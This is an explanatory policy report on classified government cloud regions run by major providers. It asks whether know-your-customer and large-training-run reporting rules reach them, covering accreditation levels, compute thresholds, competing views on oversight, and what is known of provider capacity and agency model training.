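# Classified government cloud regions and the reach of know-your-customer and training-run reporting rules

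## Classified cloud regions and know-your-customer rules explained

A classified cloud region is a group of data centres that a commercial cloud company runs for government work at the Secret or Top Secret level, with no connection to the public internet. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle sell this capacity to US defence and intelligence agencies. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to establish who its customers are before and while it serves them. Banks have had such duties for decades. Since 2021 the US government has been trying to extend them to cloud companies, partly so that they detect when a customer rents machines to train a very large artificial intelligence (AI) model. But these companies also run classified regions, which very few people may inspect and whose main customers are agencies of the government that writes the rules.

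### What makes a region classified

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network, on demand, from a shared pool. The large providers group their machines into regions, each a set of data centres in one part of a country that the provider runs as a unit. A region usually contains several "availability zones", sites with their own power and network links, so that a fire at one does not stop the others. A customer chooses a region to work in, and the software is much the same across regions.

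A classified region copies that design onto separate hardware. US classification depends on the harm that disclosure would do: "serious damage" to national security for Secret, "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. For cloud services the Defense Department adds its own scale of Impact Levels, which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) administers. In DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), Level 2 covers public and low-sensitivity information. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, meaning material that the law restricts but that is not secret. Level 5 adds more sensitive material of that kind and unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. (There is no longer a Level 1 or 3.)

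DISA requires all Level 6 infrastructure to be dedicated and separate from anything else the provider runs, so only a company under contract to a federal agency can offer the service. DISA expects the service to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one but does not consider it "commercially available". Customers reach it through SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret traffic, or through other approved circuits.

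Under a DISA requirement reproduced in STIG Viewer (2024), facilities that hold Level 6 data must also be approved to process classified information at or above the highest classification level of the information inside. Intelligence that could expose sources and methods, known as sensitive compartmented information, must be kept in a more strictly controlled room or building called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). The government inspects and accredits a SCIF's walls, doors, alarms and protection against eavesdropping, and visitors leave their phones outside. A data centre that holds only ordinary Secret material does not have to be a SCIF.

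The people who run the machines hold security clearances, which the government grants after a background investigation. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes the company's Secret cloud as operated by cleared US citizens, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) says the same about support staff for its Top Secret cloud. To see particular classified information, a clearance holder must also have a "need to know" it.

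Approval for defence work at Level 6 takes two steps. DISA first assesses the cloud service and grants a provisional authorisation, which covers only that service, not the company. The agency that wants to use the service then needs approval from its own authorising official, the government officer who accepts the risk of a system and permits it to operate. If the agency is building its own system on rented machines, it must give that official an assessment of the system. Both decisions are based on the risk to information and networks.

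DISA's guide covers cloud services only up to the Secret level. Above that level, the intelligence agencies approve cloud services under Intelligence Community Directive 503, their own policy for assessing and accepting the security risk of information systems. AWS holds accreditation under the directive for its Top Secret cloud, and under both the directive and Impact Level 6 for its Secret region.

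An air-gapped system has no network connection to the public internet or to the provider's ordinary cloud. A classified region is isolated in this sense, but it sits on a large private network with many users and is cut off only from everyone else. AWS advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud, and on the same page it offers dedicated lines into it from customers' own sites.

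### Four kinds of government cloud

Press coverage and company announcements often use "government cloud" for four arrangements that differ a good deal.

| Arrangement | Information it may hold | How customers reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified government cloud, such as AWS GovCloud | Controlled unclassified information, up to Impact Level 5 | The internet, or the Defense Department's unclassified network |
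| Secret region | Up to Secret (Impact Level 6) | SIPRNet or other approved Secret circuits |
| Top Secret region | Up to Top Secret | Dedicated lines from customers' accredited sites |
| Air-gapped equipment on a customer's own site | Whatever the site's accreditation allows | The site's local network |

GovCloud causes most of the confusion because it has restrictions that the ordinary cloud lacks but holds nothing classified. Likewise, Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* describes a Level 5 approval, which covers controlled unclassified information and requires customers to use an added set of controls. Readers therefore need to know the level of a Defense Department authorisation to tell whether it covers classified data.

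With on-site equipment, a cloud company supplies racks of machines and its cloud software, and the customer keeps them in its own building. There is no sharp line between this arrangement and an organisation running its own hardware, which is not cloud. DISA uses the term "cloud" only where one organisation offers a service to another, and excludes hardware that an organisation assembles for its own use. A rule aimed at cloud providers does not apply when an agency buys and runs its own supercomputer, because no cloud provider is involved.

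The customers of a classified region are not always agencies. DISA lets defence contractors use Level 6 services to run Secret systems for the department and, with approval, to store and process their own Secret contract data. AWS now sells a "Secret Cloud for Industry" to cleared organisations and lists "generative Super Intelligence (SI)" among its services.

That phrase means ordinary generative AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their old wording,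 as the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Agencies have used the new term inconsistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same State Department page. Official documents from late 2026 can therefore seem odd to readers who know "superintelligence" in its usual sense, a hypothetical system that surpasses people in nearly every field. On classified papers, "SI" can also be confused with the long-standing marking for "special intelligence", which comes from intercepted communications.

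### Training runs and how to measure them

A training run is the process in which an AI model learns from data. The computer feeds the model examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Using the finished model is called inference. A classified region can host training or inference. An agency that runs a purchased model on documents is doing inference, however secret the documents are.

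Regulators measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The unit is easy to mix up with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip. One is like litres and the other like litres per minute. The total for a run is roughly

number of chips × seconds of running × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak that the chips achieve.

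US policy has repeatedly used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced it, requiring developers to report models trained with more computation than that (and setting a lower figure for models trained mainly on biological sequence data). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold still appears elsewhere, for example in the law on frontier models that California passed later that year.

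A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second that runs at 40 per cent of that peak in practice would take about 69 million hours to reach 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 30,000 such chips would take a little over three months.

The threshold is an imperfect proxy for what regulators care about, the resulting model's abilities. Better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computation. Some specialised models that raise concerns about biological or chemical weapons need far less than 10^26 FLOP, as Egan and Heim (2023) conceded in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, an early and detailed proposal for applying KYC to cloud companies.

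### Why regulators look to cloud companies

Few organisations own tens of thousands of advanced chips. The upfront cost is large, so many AI developers rent them, usually through infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider supplies computing, storage and networking, and the customer runs its own software on them. With software as a service, by contrast, the customer uses a finished application such as a chatbot. An IaaS customer can do nearly anything with the machines, including training a model from scratch, and the provider need not know what the software does.

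The provider knows how much computing the customer used, because it bills by the hour for each chip. Egan and Heim base their case on this. The formula above converts chip hours to FLOP, so a provider can tell when a customer approaches a threshold without reading any code or data. Egan and Heim also point out that a cloud company can cut off access at any moment, whereas a company that sells chips abroad cannot take them back or control their use after export.

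*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) widened the argument and described cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, private firms that carry out part of a regulator's work. Airlines, for example, check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding when the law requires it. In the paper's account, cloud companies could protect AI systems from theft, record who uses how much computing, verify what customers tell regulators, and in some cases refuse service. The regulator would deal with a handful of large firms and get information from them that it now gets mainly from AI developers.

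The argument is weaker for developers that don't rent computing power. Several of the most advanced developers own their data centres or are part of a cloud company. Heim and colleagues answer that a firm's use of its own machines should count too, even if the firm calls it internal. That would widen the duty from checking customers to supervising whoever owns the hardware.

### What know-your-customer rules ask for

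US banks must run a customer identification programme, find out who really owns or controls a client company, look harder at riskier clients, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Egan and Heim propose applying the core of these rules to computing providers. When a customer wants computing above the threshold, the provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, directors and beneficial owners (the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it), and check those details against government registries. It would also keep records of the computing it supplied or refused, and report customers who match the government's high-risk profile.

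Banking also shows how such rules can fail. Regulators did little to enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and banks largely ignored them until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim expect an AI developer with something to hide to try the same thing, by dividing a project into pieces that each stay below the threshold or by spreading it over several providers.

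### Identifying a customer and reporting a training run

Cloud oversight involves two duties that discussions tend to merge. Know-your-customer rules require identifying the customer behind an account, whether that customer trains a model or hosts a website. Training-run reporting rules require telling the government when a large training run is taking place. Depending on the rule, the cloud provider or the model's developer must report.

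Know-your-customer rules and training-run reporting rules have separate origins in US policy. A January 2021 executive order required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for cloud customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets. An October 2023 order added a requirement for records of foreign customers who train large AI models. Commerce put both into one proposal, and commentators have often treated them as one rule since. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) announced the proposal on 29 January 2024.

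A provider can meet either duty without meeting the other. It might see from its billing records that a customer has used 10^26 FLOP but not know who controls the shell company that pays. Or it might know that its customer is an intelligence agency, because the agency's name is on the contract, but have no obligation to tell anyone how large a model the agency is training.

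## Three views on whether classified regions are a gap in oversight

When an intelligence agency rents chips in a classified region, the provider knows who the customer is and can estimate how much computing it uses. Hardly anyone outside a small group with clearances knows either. One view is that this is a gap in AI oversight. A second is that the secrecy is working as intended and the rules were never meant to cover such customers. A third is that the secrecy is acceptable, provided that an overseer with the right clearance can see what happens in the region.

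The writers closest to each position were mostly arguing about something else. Researchers on computing power focused on commercial AI developers. Critics of national security exemptions focused on how agencies use AI, for instance to screen travellers, and much less on how they might train it. Any account of their views on classified regions is therefore partly inference.

### How oversight through cloud providers would work

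Egan and Heim would set the threshold for their scheme at the amount of computing used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, and expected it to cover only a handful of models at first. Providers would set up warnings for themselves, for instance at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the identity checks would lose access. Customers would also describe the purpose of their work in general terms, and the provider would watch for use that did not fit, such as a pattern typical of training from a customer that had declared only inference.

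Under this scheme, the government would hear only about customers that matched the high-risk profile, not about every large run. The suggested warning signs include a US sanctions listing, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing than leading models need. Read literally, the last two could describe a secret government programme. But the identity checks require proof of incorporation and beneficial owners, which a government agency does not have. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and consult the Defense Department to ensure it met national security needs.

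Heim and colleagues also proposed a way to verify what large customers are doing. A big training run in 2024 could be recognised by its tens of thousands of chips, steady use, regular traffic among the chips and little traffic to outside networks. Providers could look for these signs without opening the customer's code or data. In one study the paper cites, software sorted AI jobs into ten model types with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that researchers in this field ran most of the test jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than in a real data centre, and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

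They also wanted providers to identify large domestic customers, not only foreign ones, so that regulators could compare an American developer's report with the provider's records.

The paper includes government agencies among cloud customers but focuses on large corporations, since few organisations have the resources to build the most advanced systems. Heim and colleagues mention classified government data as an example of sensitive material that providers already have good commercial reasons to protect. Still, their test for closer scrutiny is how much computing a customer uses, so an agency that trained a frontier model would meet it.

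Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, went much further and designed a "pause button", a worldwide system for stopping training runs above an agreed size. Cloud companies would tie all large-scale computing to a verified identity. Regulators would inspect the companies' customer records, usage logs and system settings, and check the names against international watchlists. A data centre under suspicion could face a surprise inspection like those that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request.

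One of their tools could work in an air-gapped facility. Under "offline licensing", a chip counts its own operations and, once it has used up its allowance, shuts down or slows sharply until the operator obtains a new licence. The licence could arrive on a physical device. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not discuss classified regions, but they concede that the quickest version to introduce, which relies on the chip's built-in software, may not withstand tampering by highly resourced actors. A state that controls its own secret facility would be among the best resourced of these.

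### Why it could be a gap

Oversight based on computing power depends on a reasonably complete count of large training runs, and every exempt site makes that count less reliable. A company that trains on its own machines has little reason to report itself, so Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections for such firms. Classified regions present a related conflict of interest because the customer and the regulator belong to the same government.

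Governments also have the money and the motive to build powerful systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allows national security agencies to develop AI internally where security or mission needs rule out a commercial product. It also orders a plan, due within 90 days, for giving those agencies enough advanced computing, including new high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". The plan makes it hard to dismiss the possibility of a large training run by an agency, but it doesn't prove that any agency intends one, because the same machines could run purchased models just as well.

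Concern about domestic accountability has a longer published record. In December 2023, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked the White House budget office to drop its blanket exemption of intelligence agencies and national security systems from minimum safeguards for federal AI. A day later, it wrote to four senators that recent steps towards AI transparency had largely left out national security (Brennan Center, 2023).

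Two participants in a Senate forum made the case at more length in Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*. They argued that a separate set of rules would excuse security agencies from having outsiders test their systems, from training staff and from offering recourse to people the systems harm. They cited a 2017 finding by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general that the department had run five pilot programmes for monitoring social media without measuring whether they worked. They wanted one baseline for the whole federal government, with narrow, public exceptions where a specific security need justified them.

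The law professor Ashley Deeks calls the underlying problem a "double black box". Secrecy hides what agencies do, and AI systems are hard to explain even to the people who run them. *The Double Black Box*, in Just Security, argues that officials can already use classification to avoid defending their decisions, and that opaque algorithms will make it even harder to settle who is responsible for a mistake. According to a Lawfare review of Deeks's argument, the work of overseers such as lawyers and inspectors general would become harder. In testimony, Guariglia (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also questioned whether intelligence agencies and the military were meeting their transparency and civil liberties obligations as they adopted AI so quickly.

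These critics were mainly worried about AI that sorts, flags or watches people. A training run does none of that by itself, and no one could tell from a log of chip hours whether a facial recognition system misidentifies people. But a narrower version of their argument still applies. If a national security label alone can exempt a system from the ordinary rules, outside overseers may not learn that the system exists until an agency is already using it, and perhaps not even then.

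The problem is more serious for an international agreement. If several countries agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would have to trust that the others were not exceeding the limit in secret facilities, and a government that exempted its own classified regions could hardly object when a rival did the same. Al Ramiah and colleagues take the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as models because those treaties let inspectors visit sites, so inspectors do not have to rely on what states declare.

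Know-your-customer rules would do little for people who hold this view, because nobody doubts who the customer is. Addressing their concern would require a duty to report training runs and someone outside the operating agency who can check the reports.

### Why it might not be a gap

Officials designed the customer checks for a different threat, foreign hackers. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the January 2024 proposal, Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of the bureau, said the aim was to stop them "using our own cloud infrastructure to undermine our national security interests".

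A US intelligence agency using a region built for it is about the least likely customer to pose that threat. It has a contract with the provider, an authorising official has approved its system, and the people with access hold clearances. Asking the agency for identity documents would add paperwork without providing new information. Cleared contractors are a less obvious case because they are private companies, but the government has vetted them as well.

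Holders of this view can add that agencies are already accountable. In the White House memorandum, President Trump made commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for keeping AI use consistent with civil liberties and privacy law. He ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and a classified annex for sensitive issues. Under the memorandum, accountability runs through a chain of command that starts with the democratic process and includes civilian and military leaders. On this account, voters control secret programmes through the people they elect, and this control doesn't require publishing information about the programmes.

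Another part of the memorandum is hard to reconcile with Heim and colleagues' proposal that cloud companies cut off customers who break the rules. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which military missions depend. The two do not directly contradict each other, because a half-finished training run is not yet a system that anyone depends on. But an agency under these orders would be unlikely to sign a contract that let its supplier halt a training run.

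Another argument is that wider disclosure would itself harm security. President Trump did not make that argument about training runs in the memorandum, but it is easy to construct. A foreign intelligence service could infer from a run's size and timing what an agency is building and when it might be ready. A Commerce Department file on every large run would collect such facts in one place, making it a target for spies. Heim and colleagues see a version of this danger in international schemes, where governments would have strong incentives to misuse any access that oversight of cloud companies gave them. These risks count against broad disclosure, but they are a much weaker reason to keep the facts from a few cleared officials elsewhere in the government.

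The argument from the rules' purpose also applies only to identity checks. The October 2023 order required American developers to report their own largest training runs so that the government would know what the most powerful models were and how developers had tested them. That requirement had nothing to do with foreign hackers. An agency that trained such a model would know about it, but the Commerce officials who were to receive the reports might not.

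### Oversight through cleared channels

The third view is that companies should still have to report on classified regions, but to a different recipient. Ordinary commercial regulation relies on companies being able to send their records to a civilian department, which can then send inspectors. For a classified region, only people with the right clearance and a need to know could see the records or carry out inspections.

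OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* argues that authorised overseers should be able to trace how AI contributed to a government decision, while protecting classified information. OpenAI has a commercial interest, since it also proposes that oversight bodies use its technology. The principle concerns decisions made with AI, but it could extend to training, because a reviewer who has to understand a model's part in a decision would want to know where the model came from.

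Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a classified process for testing powerful AI models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, published in Tech Policy Press, suggested keeping the tests secret but publishing the amount of computing, or the level of ability, that triggers a review. Private AI companies would then know whether the process applied to them. Export controls already set public limits on chip performance in the same way.

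The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, is concerned about models that companies finish but do not disclose. It proposes requiring disclosure of any model whose abilities reach the level set by the classified tests, whatever its stage of development. Both proposals would have companies give information to the government. In a classified region, the information would have to pass between government agencies, which routinely keep secrets from each other.

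The rules on how agencies use AI offer a partial precedent. A Just Security article urged the Biden administration, which was then drafting its national security memorandum on AI, to start from the guidance for civilian agencies and adapt it for classified information. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, the final memorandum came with a framework that banned certain uses, marked others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 replaced it, and EPIC found no comparable framework in the new text. If a cleared channel also rested on a presidential memorandum, the next president's memorandum could remove it.

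That is an argument for legislation. The two Senate forum participants wanted Congress to create an independent body like the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Treasury and the National Security Agency share responsibility for testing under the June 2026 order, and the Brennan Center has asked who will be accountable for it. It wants Congress to set testing standards and establish a clear leadership structure.

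Sceptics doubt that overseers with security clearances would be independent enough. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, published in Tech Policy Press, objects that the order leaves the most important judgements about powerful AI to an intelligence agency with a culture of secrecy. It also cites news that the administration had asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian office for testing AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. People who hold the first view would say that little had changed if a report on a secret training run went only to another secretive agency.

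### What the disagreement turns on

Part of the disagreement is over whether a few cleared overseers can stand in for the public, a question about democracy that no evidence will settle. Much of the rest depends on questions that evidence or legal analysis could resolve.

Whether the gap matters now depends first on hardware. If no classified region holds enough advanced chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the gap is hypothetical for now, and people who hold the second view have little reason to worry. If one does hold enough, it matters whether agencies train large models there or only run and adapt models they buy.

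The views also rest on different assumptions about who already knows of large training runs. The second view is much more convincing if inspectors general, congressional committees or other officials outside the operating agency routinely learn of them. The third becomes practical if the provider's cleared staff keep usage records that an overseer could read. A treaty would depend on what foreign inspectors could detect from outside, through power use, construction or chip purchases, since they would not hold American clearances.

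The legal dispute over identity checks is about whether the rules cover a US agency as a customer, and whether they treat a cleared contractor differently. A reporting rule might bind the cloud company, the developer or neither when the work is for the government. If a company owes one agency a report that another agency has classified, someone needs the authority to decide which obligation takes priority.

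## What the providers run, and whether a large training run would fit

No provider publishes the number of AI chips in its classified regions. Amazon comes closest, having announced two building plans, one with a figure for electricity and the other for chips. Once the machines are in place, either plan could provide enough computing power for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but nothing public shows that they are in place yet. Microsoft, Google and Oracle have released much less, mainly lists of services and the dates the government authorised them.

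### Amazon

AWS opened its first classified region, Top Secret-East, in 2014. Amazon describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud to be accredited for classified work. AWS added a Secret region in 2017. Marzouk's *AWS stores US spy agency data in Secret Region* reports that AWS built it for the 17 organisations of the US intelligence community, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. Other federal customers could use it if they had access to a Secret network and their own contract.

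AWS now has two regions at each level. The newest, Secret-West, opened on 22 October 2025. AWS (2025) said it would make applications respond faster for users in the western United States and let customers keep working if the eastern region fails, reasons that have little to do with training AI. The Army's chief information officer called it a "highly resilient backup site" in a statement that appeared in Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers*. Machines that an agency holds in reserve for emergencies are a poor fit for a training run that would occupy them for months.

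In June 2026, AWS opened Secret Cloud for Industry to general use, giving private companies wider access to the Secret region. Before then, contractors on classified programmes generally had to build and maintain their own computer rooms. Amazon says they can now set up a classified environment in days and pay only for what they use. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which supervises cleared contractors, must approve each one, and the contractor then connects over a private line from its own secure site. Northrop Grumman was the first to move work to the service. Federally funded research centres and university laboratories that do defence research can also use it. So far it runs only in Secret-East.

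Amazon is offering these organisations up to $20 million in credits for moving existing work to the cloud. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the full amount would buy 10 million chip-hours, about a seventh of what a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs. A contractor that wanted to train a model on that scale would have to find most of the money elsewhere.

In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, opened a cloud environment with Amazon Web Services for Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is a category in US law for information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. The environment links the agency's laboratories and factories, and the agency plans to use it for engineering, simulation and data analysis (NNSA, 2026). It will also host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a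 national programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The agency has not said whether those projects include training models or how many chips they will have.

AWS is also subsidising the move of intelligence work to its cloud through a $1 billion incentive programme, which Edwards (2026) reported in July in *AWS Launches $1B IC Cloud Incentive Program, Expands AI Investments*.

### Microsoft, Google and Oracle

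Microsoft sells two classified clouds, Azure Government Secret and Azure Government Top Secret. The second became generally available in 2021 with more than 60 services. By then, Microsoft had obtained approval under the intelligence agencies' security policy, and its buildings met Intelligence Community Directive 705, the construction standard for SCIFs. Data Center Dynamics noted that Microsoft did not disclose where the Top Secret regions were. Microsoft also leaves both classified clouds out of the public tables that compare features across its government services, and tells customers to ask their account team what is available there.

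Google instead offers an air-gapped product, Google Distributed Cloud, which puts what SiliconANGLE (2024) called "a miniature version of Google Cloud" in a customer's own data centre. In April 2024, Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced approval for Secret and Top Secret work by intelligence agencies and for Top Secret work by the Defense Department. Approval at Impact Level 6 came a year later and also covered a separate air-gapped appliance (Palmer, 2025). Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists the services within that approval, including AI search and virtual machine backup.

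Each customer has its own installation, so Google's classified capacity is probably spread over many sites. A very large training run would fit only if one customer had ordered an unusually large installation.

Oracle (2020) announced its National Security Regions in September 2020. In February 2022 the Defense Department authorised them for Top Secret work, including special access programmes, which restrict information to named people even among those with the highest clearance. Oracle (2022) gave no figure for the regions' size. Oracle describes them in its product literature as identical to its full-scale commercial regions. They connect only to government networks such as SIPRNet and JWICS, which carries Top Secret intelligence.

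"Identical" refers to the design and range of services, and a region with every service can still be tiny. Oracle also sells air-gapped regions to governments and companies worldwide, and says it can fit the full set of services into three racks. The densest AI systems on the market hold 72 chips per rack, so three racks filled entirely with them would have 216 chips and take about 16 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

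### The contracts behind the regions

Three contracts account for much of this construction. The CIA awarded the first, Commercial Cloud Services (C2S), to AWS in 2013 on behalf of all the intelligence agencies, and AWS built its Top Secret region to fulfil it. In November 2020 the CIA chose AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM for the successor, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E). The five companies compete for individual orders, so an agency no longer depends on a single supplier.

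The Defense Department buys cloud services through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). In December 2022 it chose AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as JWCC providers, for work at every level from unclassified to Top Secret. Google has used JWCC to supply cloud services to the Navy, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Google Distributed Cloud Achieves DOD Impact Level 6 Authorization*. JWCC's $9 billion ceiling limits what the department may spend but does not oblige it to spend anything.

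Contract values are a weak guide to computing power, because the spending can cover storage, databases or AI chips, but they do give a sense of scale. Amazon's plan to invest up to $50 billion in government capacity, announced in November 2025, is more than five times the JWCC ceiling. The company evidently expects far larger orders than the department planned for in 2022.

### CoreWeave and Leidos

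CoreWeave rents AI chips to several of the largest AI developers and is much more specialised than the four big cloud companies. In July 2026 it announced a partnership with Leidos, a defence contractor, to run its cloud in data centres accredited as SCIFs. The services it intends for intelligence and defence agencies include training and fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset (CoreWeave, 2026). Leidos would handle accreditation and the connection to agencies' own systems.

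So far this is a statement of intent. The companies call the features "envisioned", and the amount of computing will depend on what agencies need and what Congress funds. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, sees clearance as CoreWeave's difficulty, since it already has access to chips. A company that can fill a large hall with chips for a commercial customer could presumably do the same in an accredited building, once the building and cleared staff were ready.

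### Allied countries

Several US allies are buying similar services, mostly from the same companies. In July 2024 the Australian government announced a Top Secret cloud that AWS would build in Australia for its defence and intelligence agencies, at a cost of at least A$2 billion. The Financial Times reported in October 2021 that Britain's three main intelligence agencies, GCHQ, MI5 and MI6, had signed a contract with AWS to hold classified material. The British defence ministry signed an agreement with Google in 2025 for the air-gapped version of Google Cloud. Whether American rules would treat these agencies as foreign customers is a separate legal question.

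AWS also became the first cloud provider approved for NATO Restricted work in all the alliance's member states, after an evaluation by Spain's cryptology centre (Stanciuc, 2026, *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work*). NATO Restricted is the lowest of the alliance's four classification levels, so the approval does not give NATO an equivalent of the American Secret regions. No chip count is public for the Australian or British sites either.

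### Whether agencies train models there

Nearly all the public evidence concerns finished models. In May 2024 Microsoft deployed a generative model, disconnected from the internet, for US intelligence agencies. A company executive cited by Fortune (2024) said it was the first major language model to run this way. Oracle later put a generative AI service in its Top Secret regions, and Intelligence Community News' *OCI Gen AI available in Oracle’s Top Secret Classified regions* names xAI as one of the model suppliers.

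The Defense Department expanded this kind of use in May 2026 by signing agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle to deploy their AI on its classified networks. DefenseScoop (2026) quoted the department as aiming to use the AI at "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7)". DISA's guide has no Level 7, but officials use the label for networks above Secret.

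By September the department used commercial models on classified systems so routinely that replacing one supplier was a large project. It had fallen out with Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake, and his remedy was to buy from several companies. If the department had been preparing to train a leading model of its own, this dispute would have been an obvious time to mention it.

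When an analyst asks a trained model about a secret report, nothing from the report remains in the model after the session ends. But if engineers train the model on the report, parts of it can later appear in answers to other users.

MIT Technology Review reported in 2026, citing a defence official, that the Defense Department planned to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would go into an accredited data centre and be trained there. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Officials first wanted to test how well models did with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

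Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised the main objection in the coverage. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* recounts Mehta's warning that if the whole Defense Department used one model, people might learn things from it that they were not cleared to know. That risk gives agencies a reason to train several small models for separate groups of users instead of one large model.

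Interest in smaller models predates this plan. Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025) described work by Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, to make the department's records usable for models with a local and specific purpose. The records are often incomplete. When the military rerouted an aircraft, for instance, the reason was in a chat system and nobody collected it. A model cannot learn how officers make such decisions from records that lack the reasons.

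An article from AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and intelligence, describes how the training might work. Engineers would first fine-tune the model on unclassified military text, so that it learns the vocabulary and the form of a briefing, then continue on an air-gapped system with selected classified documents. The article does not establish that any agency has used this method. Vincent also mentions "government-tuned" models on GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform, but that platform is unclassified.

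Fine-tuning of this sort is tiny beside the reporting threshold. Training takes roughly six FLOP for each of the model's internal numbers, or parameters, and each token, a word or piece of a word. Suppose that an agency fine-tunes a model of 400 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, about as much text as 100,000 books. The total is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP,

or about one four-thousandth of 10^26. A cluster of 512 chips of the type that developers used in 2023 could finish it in a day and a half. Any of the four big providers could plausibly have that many in a classified region already.

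A common rule of thumb, from research DeepMind published in 2022, is that developers get the most from their computing when they train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 10^26 FLOP from scratch would train a model of about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Few agencies can have that much useful secret text, so most of the data would have to be public, and a company could train on public data more cheaply in an ordinary data centre. The model could then move to the classified region for a small final stage of training.

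This makes a very large training run in a classified region unlikely for an ordinary language model, but it doesn't rule one out. Intelligence agencies hold enormous archives of satellite images and intercepted signals, which could supply far more data than their documents do. Developers also spend a growing share of computing on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is scored on the results. An agency could do this with little text, using a secret simulation of a computer network or an air battle, for example.

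The providers offer tools for training models. Amazon's plan for government customers includes SageMaker, its service for training and customising models. NVIDIA says that public-sector customers of AWS's planned "AI factories", data centres built around AI chips, will be able to "train and deploy massive models". These are sales descriptions, and they don't show whether any customer actually trains models.

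No agency has confirmed training a large model in a classified region or published the size of any model it trained there. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained in July that the Defense Department had not told Congress or the public how it was using the new companies' tools. Senator Warren is a critic of the department's AI contracts, but the published agreements do not specify how the department uses the tools.

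### How large a run would fit

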